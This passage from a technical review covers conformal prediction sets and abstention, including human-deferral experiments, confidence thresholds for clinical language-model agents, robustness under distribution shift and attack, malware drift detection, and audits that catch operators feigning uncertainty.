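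The probability of the catch-all label makes no difference once the label is in the set. If billing had a probability of 0.60, returns 0.39 and "none of these" 0.01, sending the message to billing would have an expected benefit of 8.73, compared with 5 for asking a person. A company that sorts thousands of ordinary messages would do better with the cost rule. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* warns that guarding against the worst case may not suit a particular use.

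For a cautious decision-maker, a set with a catch-all label is no more useful than an abstention, so the share of such sets limits how often the system can act. In Azizi's test of CPQ, 85% of sets contained the "everything else" label, so a user following the worst-case rule could have acted on at most 15% of questions.

Kiyani and colleagues also design the sets to maximize the average guaranteed benefit while keeping coverage at the target. The best sets for this aim need not contain every label whose score passes a single threshold. With a catch-all label, this aim would favor leaving the label out where including it would reduce the benefit most, and using the allowed misses there. CPQ's large penalty on "everything else" has a similar effect, but the penalty is the same for every question, regardless of what the user would do with the answer.

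### Reviewing the work of language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents does not assume, as KnowNo does, that the person is perfect. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent read the patient's records, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts with confidence above a threshold stood, and a clinician would review the rest. The method does not use prediction sets.

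The agents could choose "yes", "no" or one of two indeterminate verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity. An indeterminate verdict was the correct answer in 20% of the audits. Choosing one is therefore an answer that can be right or wrong, whereas sending the audit to a clinician is an abstention. When an agent is very confident that the records are insufficient, the system accepts that verdict without review.

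The reliability of the whole system is

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases right, but no clinicians reviewed them. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the audits and tested it on the other half, where the lower 95% confidence bound on reliability had to reach 76%.

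| Agent | Accuracy without review, first half | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Least reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more reviews. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The formula implies that about 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

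GLM-5.2 needed the fewest reviews but failed the test, because its estimated reliability was barely above the target and the confidence bound was well below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence levels, and none of them gave a usable threshold, so it passed only because clinicians would have reviewed every case.

The assumed 90% clinician accuracy matters a lot, since the deferred audits are probably harder than average for clinicians too. If clinicians got only 75% of them right, Claude Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. The last column of the table is therefore more useful to a hospital than the pass or fail result, because the hospital can compare it with its own clinicians' accuracy on such cases.

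The assumption also explains why every agent had to send more than 90% of its audits to review when the target rose to 85%. Chatrath and colleagues add five percentage points to the target when they choose the threshold, to allow for chance variation in the first half of the data. That raised the working target to 90%, the same as the clinicians' assumed accuracy, and no agent's accepted verdicts were that accurate.

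## Experiments on how people use sets and deferrals

Simulations of deferral usually assume that the person's accuracy is fixed, as Chatrath and colleagues did with their clinicians. But people may read a deferral as a hint about the answer, or trust a prediction set that omits the correct answer.

### How people respond to a deferral notice

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred. The screen varied in whether it mentioned the deferral and whether it showed the AI's prediction, and each person saw 20 photographs under each of the four combinations. The table gives their accuracy, with the two "prediction shown" figures derived from the averages in the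 paper.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |

The notice raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when people could not see the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people thought the notice meant the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not test this.

Showing the AI's prediction did more harm than good. Without the notice, it raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. People and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs, so people already agreed with most of the correct predictions and had less to gain from seeing them. At these rates, showing predictions would help overall only if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred photographs. It was right on half of the balanced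 selection used in the experiment and on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred, so showing its predictions would probably do slight harm in practice too.

A deferral notice had a worse effect in a trial with professionals. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians nine written cases each, describing patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

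The clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw an AI score for every condition. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers considered harmful. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld scores were correct. A real system would not have the diagnoses, so its deferrals would be less well chosen.

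The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was in the harmful group.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions treated anyway | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The notice prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Out of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 31 on their own and 42 when the AI deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

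Some clinicians may have read the deferral as a "no", even though everyone in that group had to confirm before continuing that a deferral gave no opinion either way. Alternatively, the conditions whose scores were still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the deferred one.

The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with the cases without AI, but not with the other AI group, so the evidence that the notice is better than showing harmful scores is weaker than it appears from the table. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could also explain part of the difference.

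Clinicians who have used such tools may be less affected by the notice. It raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and physicians.

In the Serengeti study, participants answered one question about each photograph, and the deferral notice applied to the whole question. The clinicians saw a deferral on one condition beside scores for others. A set with a null label, such as {billing, none of these}, is more like the clinicians' screen, because it names one possibility and leaves the rest open. Staff might then give too much weight to billing. A company measuring its staff's accuracy on deferred messages should therefore do so with the notice on the screen.

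### Sets compared with other displays

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that prediction sets help people in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They registered their main comparisons in advance and recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and choosing the type of a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone learned the right answer after each trial.

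To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top three labels included the true one, then chose alpha so that the conformal sets would have the same coverage. The conformal sets were shorter, with 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, and grew longer when the model was less certain.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). People with conformal sets also did better than people without help. For the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

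Much of the benefit comes from singletons, sets with exactly one label, where Cresswell and colleagues found the largest gains. They repeated the Reddit task with 50 new people and a less efficient score, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before at each set size, but they saw fewer singletons.

People with conformal sets still did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks, and outperformed it only on the briefly shown photographs. The model's top label was right for 67.2% of the Reddit comments, so a person who always chose it would have beaten the average participant by 8 points.

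People chose a label from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage. For the Reddit comments, both figures were 92%. This would lead to good answers only if the 8% of cases in which people chose a label outside the set were mostly ones where the set didn't contain the correct label, so the matching figures alone don't show that their trust was well judged.

Sets were less helpful in a study with more labels. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 had severe blur or artificial snow or frost. Each person saw one of four displays: no prediction, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. The top-label and top-ten displays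 included the model's probabilities, but the conformal sets did not.

People shown conformal sets did no better on ordinary photographs than people shown the top label or the top ten labels, and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage on distorted photographs, especially when the sets were small.

Differences in coverage probably explain much of this pattern, because Zhang and colleagues did not match coverage across the displays. The table shows how often each display included the true label for photographs that were hard for the model.

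| Hard photographs | Top ten includes true label | Set includes true label | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| 20 distorted | 8 | 18 | 60 |

On the ordinary photographs, the sets were three times as long as the top-ten list and slightly less likely to include the correct label. On the distorted ones, people had to search through about 60 labels, but the sets usually included the correct one. The method did not guarantee this, because the distorted photographs were not exchangeable with the calibration data.

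Sets may also increase people's trust in a model without making their answers more accurate. In a small test by Babbar and colleagues, 30 people labelled 18 photographs with the help of either the model's top label or a conformal set. For six of the photographs, the top label was wrong but the set contained the true label, so the selection favoured sets. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but people with sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 in the other group. With only 15 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

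### When the set leaves out the answer

Babbar and colleagues also tested D-CP, their method that defers some cases before it builds sets for the rest. They showed 15 photographs to 60 people, half with ordinary conformal sets and half with D-CP. Accuracy was 76% with D-CP and 67% with ordinary sets (p = 0.002).

The choice of photographs favoured D-CP. For the three that it deferred, the researchers picked cases where the ordinary set had missed the true label. For the other 12, they picked cases where both sets contained it and D-CP's was shorter. A real deferral rule would also remove some sets that contained the true label and keep some misleading ones. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picked images are not exchangeable with the calibration data, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. The researchers told participants on screen that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was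 in the set, but the ordinary sets missed it for a fifth of the photographs.

On the 12 photographs that D-CP kept, accuracy was 88% with its shorter sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.058). Based on these figures and the overall averages, the shorter sets account for a little over half of D-CP's total advantage and the three deferrals account for the rest.

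People who saw ordinary sets for the three deferred photographs chose one of the wrong labels in the set 93% of the time, so they were right at most 7% of the time. For a photograph of a forest, for example, the set contained "willow tree", "snake", "ray", "crocodile" and "lizard". The D-CP group saw no set for these photographs, only a message that the classifier was unsure and did not want to mislead them. The averages imply that this group was right about 28% of the time. The photographs were hard for both groups, but the ordinary sets misled most of the people who might otherwise have answered correctly.

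A set can also mislead people when it contains the true label. On the 12 kept photographs, 19% of the ordinary group's answers were wrong labels from the set, and these made up nearly all of that group's errors. With D-CP's shorter sets, 6% of answers were wrong labels from the set.

The experiment cannot show whether people would have looked beyond the five wrong labels in the forest set if "none of these" had appeared beside them, because D-CP replaced the whole set with a message. A null label might have warned people that the set was unreliable.

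### Letting people choose outside the set

People who follow misleading sets might do better if they could choose a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 images with added visual noise. Each image belonged to one of 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and then pick any category outside the set. In both versions, people could choose any category when the set was empty.

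People were more accurate under the strict version at all useful alphas. This is surprising because the strict version makes a right answer impossible whenever a non-empty set misses the true label. Without any set, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

Restricting people to the labels in the set can increase the number they get right. Suppose the sets miss the true label for 100 of 1,000 images, and people who are free to leave the set get 40 of those 100 right. This freedom improves overall accuracy only if people lose fewer than 40 right answers on the other 900 images, about 4.4% of them, by rejecting sets that contain the true label. Since the strict version did better, the losses on covered images must have been larger than the gains on missed ones.

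The result may not carry over to experts. The participants were members of the public who saw only the image, so they had no information that the classifier lacked. A doctor who has spoken to the patient may have a good reason to reject every label in the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with domain experts.

They also propose choosing alpha by how well people do with the sets, instead of fixing the coverage in advance. A low alpha gives long sets that people find hard to use, and a high alpha gives short sets that often miss the answer. With 120 calibration images, there are only 120 different thresholds to compare, and one person's answer gives information about many of them:

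- If the person picks the true label from a set, assume they would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it.
- If the person picks a wrong label although the true one was there, assume they would also have failed with any larger set.
- If the true label was missing, every smaller set would have failed too.

The method starts with the middle threshold, so each answer settles the result for at least half of the thresholds not yet tested on that round. This finds a good alpha with far fewer answers than testing each threshold separately. Researchers can't check the assumptions for a single answer, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. On average, though, people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on very easy images.

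In the lenient version, people could choose "Other" instead of a listed label with every non-empty set, so its presence gave no information about the image. A catch-all label such as the joker or "everything else" appears only in some sets, to warn that the answer may be missing. None of these six studies tests such a warning. Bondi and colleagues isolated the effect of a deferral notice, but without prediction sets. Babbar and colleagues changed the set sizes and the deferrals together. A direct test would show people the same sets with and without a null label, and the system's own rule would determine which sets get one. The studies also used classifiers built for a single task, so they cannot show how people treat an "I don't know" from a chatbot that can explain itself.

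### From coverage to a decision

A person given a prediction set must still choose among its labels, even if the set has perfect coverage. Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that coverage does not determine how they should choose. Someone with reliable probabilities can choose the action with the lowest expected loss, but someone with only a prediction set has no single best way to try to minimize that loss.

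Suppose half of the company's messages concern billing, a third returns, and a sixth technical support. At a target coverage of 95%, a new message gets the set {returns, technical support}. Missing a technical fault costs $8 and missing a return costs $5. Two employees could reason as follows.

| | Chance of returns | Chance of technical support | Expected loss if sent to returns | Expected loss if sent to technical support |
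|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales the usual frequencies to 95% | 63% | 32% | $2.53 | $3.17 |
| Splits the chances equally | 50% | 50% | $4.00 | $2.50 |

The two employees have the same set and the same costs, but one sends the message to returns and the other to technical support. The right choice depends on how often each label is correct when this particular set appears, which the coverage guarantee doesn't give. The first employee also wrongly applies the 95% average to this one set, leaving 5% for billing, which adds the same loss to both actions.

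Hullman and colleagues make an exception for people who want to guard against the worst outcome, since Kiyani and colleagues proved which rule is best for such people. Hullman and colleagues also point out that experts often have information the model lacks, so a probability or coverage level that is correct given the model's information may be wrong given the expert's.

The gains found by Cresswell and colleagues are the main evidence against the critique. Their paper appeared a year before it, but shows that people can benefit from sets without being given a rule for using them. Hullman and colleagues accept that the lack of a single best rule is not necessarily a reason to avoid sets, because people may not use probabilities ideally either.

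However, the largest gains came from sets with a single label, where people don't have to choose among labels. The critique applies mainly to longer sets, where the evidence of a benefit is weaker. The model alone also outperformed people using sets on two of the three tasks. This fits another point from Hullman and colleagues, that automation should usually give the best decisions when people have no information beyond the model's.

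They also consider accuracy a poor measure of decisions. A doctor who correctly judges melanoma to be the most likely diagnosis has not reasoned badly if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, as Cresswell and colleagues did. As a result, accuracy in the clinicians' trial fell under deferral by an amount small enough that it could be due to chance, even though clearly more patients went untreated.

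The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to comparing sets with probabilities. On ordinary photographs, where the model's probabilities were reliable, people did at least as well with a list of ten labels and their probabilities as with a conformal set. They did better with the sets only on distorted photographs, where the probabilities were unreliable, but this may have been because the sets had higher coverage there.

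## Abstention under changed or hostile inputs

The ranking argument behind the coverage guarantee fails when deployment inputs differ from calibration inputs. The threshold does not change and every message still gets a prediction set, but the true label's score may exceed the threshold at a rate far above alpha.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, gives a limit on the damage:

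coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the true labels' scores in calibration and in deployment, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The proof uses only one event, a score at or below the threshold. If a postal strike changes a fifth of the company's messages and leaves the rest unchanged, δ is at most 0.2, so coverage is at least 70%. The company can't calculate δ from unlabelled messages. If it had labels for recent messages, it could measure coverage directly.

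Abstention doesn't automatically make up for lost coverage, because it relies on the same scores. In the earlier example with 600 singletons and 20 empty sets per 1,000 messages, 13.3% of the singletons were wrong at 90% coverage. If coverage falls to 80% and the set sizes stay the same, 180 singletons are wrong, or 30%. The sorter abstains as often as before, and the company's estimate from counting its sets is still 13.3%.

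Recalibrating on the changed inputs restores coverage, but it can make the system nearly useless. Li trained a language model to sort network traffic into five categories, with a 95% coverage target. On one dataset, random changes to features that an attacker could influence cut coverage to 39%. Recalibrating on similarly changed traffic brought it back to 95%, but the prediction sets then averaged 4.2 of the five labels. The system sends everything except singletons to an analyst, so an average that high means analysts would get at least 80% of the traffic.

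The model's top label was right for only 32% of the changed traffic, and no choice of threshold can improve that accuracy. On another dataset, where the top label was still right 92% of the time, recalibration raised coverage from 85% to 95%, and most sets remained close to one label in size.

### Molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds

Drug chemists often need predictions about molecules unlike any in the training data. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) studied molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds. A scaffold is a molecule's rings and the links between them, without the side chains.

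They put 70% of the molecules into a training pool, starting with those that had the most common scaffolds. Each remaining molecule had a scaffold that occurred only once in the data. They calibrated the same model once on molecules held back from the pool and once on some of the molecules with new scaffolds, then tested both versions on the same set of molecules, all with new scaffolds. The experiment used a 90% target and 18 repetitions, and included a control that split the molecules at random.

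One task was to predict lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Lipophilicity is a number, so the prediction set is an interval. The other task was to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. For this task, the table gives coverage with and without the non-empty rule, which adds the top label to any empty set. Molecules that don't cross the barrier are the minority class.

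| Calibration molecules | Lipophilicity | Barrier, with rule → without | Barrier minority class, with rule → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split (control) | 90.5% | 93.0% → 90.6% | 78.7% → 77.1% |
| From the training pool | 84.1% | 96.8% → 94.5% | 90.9% → 89.1% |
| New scaffolds | 90.4% | 95.2% → 90.1% | 86.6% → 83.4% |

For lipophilicity, calibrating on the pool left coverage about six percentage points below target. Calibrating on new scaffolds fixed this by making the intervals 15% wider, but it required 428 labelled molecules with new scaffolds, which a chemist starting on a new family of compounds wouldn't have.

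On the barrier task, coverage stayed above the target even with the wrong calibration set, although no theorem guarantees this. The new molecules were apparently easier for this model, since its probabilities were more accurate on them than in the control. A change in inputs can therefore raise coverage as well as lower it.

The non-empty rule makes the barrier results look more robust than they are. In the two rows where the calibration and test molecules were exchangeable, it accounts for most of the coverage above 90%. Minority-class coverage fell short even in the control, so the shared threshold caused that shortfall, as in the earlier drug-screening data. With new-scaffold calibration, separate thresholds raised minority coverage to 94.2% and the average set size from 1.10 labels to 1.19.

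Srivastava and Kassetty also checked which molecules the system would abstain on. They ranked the molecules by interval width for lipophilicity and, in effect, by disagreement among three models for the barrier task. The ranking followed conflicting labels more closely than it followed novelty. They measured label conflict by how much the known answers varied among the ten most similar training molecules.

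| Rank correlation | Lipophilicity | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention score and conflicting labels | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Abstention score and novelty | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Abstention score and novelty, after adjusting for conflicting labels | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Error and conflicting labels | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Error and novelty | 0.22 | 0.04 |

For lipophilicity, this emphasis was wrong because novelty predicted errors better than conflicting labels did. Abstention worked well on the barrier task, where the 10% of molecules ranked highest for abstention had nearly five times the average error rate. The study can't fully separate the effects of novelty and conflicting labels, because a novel molecule's nearest neighbours are relatively distant, so their labels tend to conflict.

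Conformal calibration didn't affect the lipophilicity ranking because it widens every interval by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Abstention didn't help choose molecules for the laboratory either. Of the 124 molecules with the highest predicted values, 61.5% were hits, meaning their true values were as high as those of the top fifth of training molecules. Removing the fifth of molecules with the widest intervals before making this selection lowered the hit rate to 59.1%. The study used only one type of model. A different model that better represents distance from the training data might abstain on more of the novel molecules.

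### Rejecting malware that has drifted

Malware writers change their code to escape detection, so a detector's calibration data go out of date quickly. Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, used conformal scores to reject apps that had drifted from the training data. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explained why this could work and built a faster successor, Transcendent.

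Both systems check whether a new app fits the single label the classifier gave it. Suppose the classifier calls an app benign, and only 12 of 1,000 benign calibration apps are at least as unusual for that class. The app's credibility is then 0.012. If the threshold for benign apps is 0.05, the system rejects the prediction and quarantines the app until an analyst can examine it. Such low values would be rare if the data were exchangeable, so a run of them suggests the apps have changed. The method gives no guarantee about the error rate of the apps it accepts.

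The original test of Transcend simulated drift by combining two collections of apps, which probably made the drifted apps too easy to spot. Barbero and colleagues used 259,235 Android apps from five years, trained and calibrated on the first year, and tested on the other four. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags. The classifier became worse than random in under a year without rejection, but F1 on the accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years when rejection was used.

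For two versions of the method, F1 on the rejected apps was zero, which shows only that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have been wrong about every rejected app, but F1 doesn't count benign apps that the classifier correctly passes.

The system rejected about 26 apps a day, which the paper compares with an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. This comparison is too favourable because the sample had only about 142 apps a day. At the same rejection rate, a service that scanned 10,000 apps a day would have to examine nearly 1,900.

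*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) tests rejection on Windows files packed to hide their contents. The classifier's F1 fell to 72% on these files.

A longer test on recent Android apps was less encouraging. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month, even though each classifier got 400 new labels a month and each threshold was set with a target of 400 rejections a month.

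Abstention raised F1 on the accepted apps by 6 to 7 percentage points for all four versions of Transcendent, but lowered it for nine of the other twelve combinations. The best version of Transcendent reached an F1 of only 45%. This is consistent with the earlier result above 80%, because Herzog and colleagues used different apps and replaced Transcendent's own thresholds with ones that needed no labels.

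Whether abstention helped could depend on the choice of score. With one classifier, HCC, abstaining by one score cut F1 from 39% to 26%, while abstaining by another raised it to 43%. The first score ranked errors better, but abstaining by it also withheld many correct malware detections, which lowered F1.

Some errors also had low uncertainty scores. CADE, another of the systems, measures how far an app lies from the centre of each known class. Among the 1% of apps that were most familiar by this measure, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, compared with a typical rate of 8.1% for all apps, and reviewers would not see these errors. Even with the best score, the 400 most uncertain apps in a month included only 31% of that month's errors, compared with 12% for 400 apps chosen at random.

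The thresholds didn't keep the workload steady either. Herzog and colleagues reset them every month using the previous six months of scores, aiming to reject 11.7% of apps on average, but the actual averages ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%.

### Interference that hides or creates doubt

Someone who can influence a system's inputs may be able to raise or lower its confidence. If the system is confident in the wrong label for a harmful input, the prediction set can contain only that label. The system then acts on the label without human review, so abstention offers no protection.

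Making inputs look uncertain, by contrast, enlarges the prediction sets. Larger sets are more likely to contain the true label, so coverage may even rise, but the extra referrals overwhelm the reviewers. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which Lorenz and colleagues showed that tampering with training data can cause this overload.

Suppose the company's inbox grows to 10,000 messages a day and its staff can review 500. At an abstention rate of 4%, staff get 400 messages a day and review them all. If interference raises the rate to 12%, they get 1,200, and 700 a day go unreviewed. After five days, the backlog is 3,500. Even if the rate then returns to 4%, staff can review only 100 extra messages a day, so the backlog takes another 35 days to clear.

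This happens if only 800 messages a day, 8% of the total, change from answered to deferred. The customers whose messages were uncertain anyway also suffer. If staff choose at random from the first day's queue, each message has only a 42% chance of being reviewed that day.

The company could let the sorter answer the overflow, but this would release its least certain answers and give an attacker a way to avoid review. Reviewing only the 500 most uncertain messages could be just as bad, because most of them might be the attacker's. It would be safer to prioritize messages where a mistake would do serious harm, reserve some reviews for a random sample, and investigate any sudden rise in the abstention rate.

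### What robust methods guarantee

Robust conformal prediction keeps coverage at or above the target for any change to the input up to a stated size. Many methods do this by computing the most favourable score each label could have had before such a change, and including the label if that score passes the threshold.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a simpler approach. They add random noise to every input, both in calibration and in use, and calibrate to a stricter target. The noise blurs small differences between inputs, so a small change can lower coverage only by a limited amount. For noise from a normal distribution, the limit is

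coverage after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(coverage before) − r ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, r is the size of the largest allowed change and σ is the scale of the noise. If r is half of σ, coverage of 90% could fall to 78%. To guarantee 90% after the change, the user must calibrate to 96.3%. The requirement rises quickly with the size of the change:

| Largest change ÷ noise scale | Calibration target for 90% robust coverage | Fewest calibration examples for a finite threshold |
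|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

With 99 calibration examples and a change as large as the noise scale, the threshold would be the highest of the 99 scores. More noise would relax the target, but it would also make the inputs harder to classify.

This method runs the model once per input. It processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while an earlier method that produced sets of similar size took almost six hours. The new method's guarantee holds on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

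The stricter target makes the sets larger. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied a related method to street photographs, marking every area that may contain a given kind of object. Protection against small changes enlarged the marked area by about a third, from 18.9% to 25.2% of the picture for pedestrians and from 8.3% to 11.0% for cars.

Other methods can enlarge prediction sets much more. According to *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), an early method based on random noise often gives overly large sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that set size grows steeply with one of the two measures of allowed change. In 34% of trials with one variant, the threshold was so loose that it excluded nothing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) mentions an alternative with smaller sets, which protects against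 most changes of the allowed size instead of the worst one.

Robust sets make false certainty less likely, but they usually produce fewer singletons, so a company that acts only on singletons will send more cases to its reviewers, who become easier to overload. The guarantee also does not cover changes larger than the stated size, such as a new molecular scaffold or a completely rewritten piece of malware.

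If the company knows which features an attacker can influence, it can leave them out of the model's input. In Li's tests, an attacker with access to the model's scores lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points even after calibration on randomly changed traffic. When the model used only features the attacker could not influence, none of 180 attempted attacks changed its input, so the prediction sets stayed the same. Leaving out the other features lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points.

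### When the operator feigns uncertainty

A system's operator can also abuse abstention. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It labels their applications "uncertain" and sends them through a long review with demanding requirements, so that many give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender appears cautious.

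An operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without making its answers less accurate. In a test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% afterwards, so an audit of accuracy alone would not have detected the change.

The proposed audit compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is about 60% confident in a set of predictions but gets 94% of them right, the low confidence is suspicious. The auditor runs the model on reference cases with known answers, groups the predictions by confidence, and looks for groups with a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In the loan data, the gap reached 11 percentage points at the confidence level where the targeted applicants had ended up. In a test on photographs, it reached 58 points.

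A dishonest lender could report false confidence figures, and an honest one may not want to reveal its model. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one model and proves that this model made each prediction on the reference cases and that every gap is below a public limit, while the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

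The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model. For a larger model that estimated age from face photographs, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per case, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days on the same equipment.

The audit can detect the abuse only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. Failing the audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. The lender could reduce confidence less sharply to make the gap harder to find, but the targeted applicants would then be harder to separate from the others.

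A lender could also leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use a smaller alpha for one group. Those applicants' sets would more often contain both "will repay" and "will default", which would give the lender an excuse to abstain. The probabilities would pass the calibration audit, and the group's coverage would be above the target. An auditor would have to compare abstention rates between groups for which the model is equally accurate to catch this.
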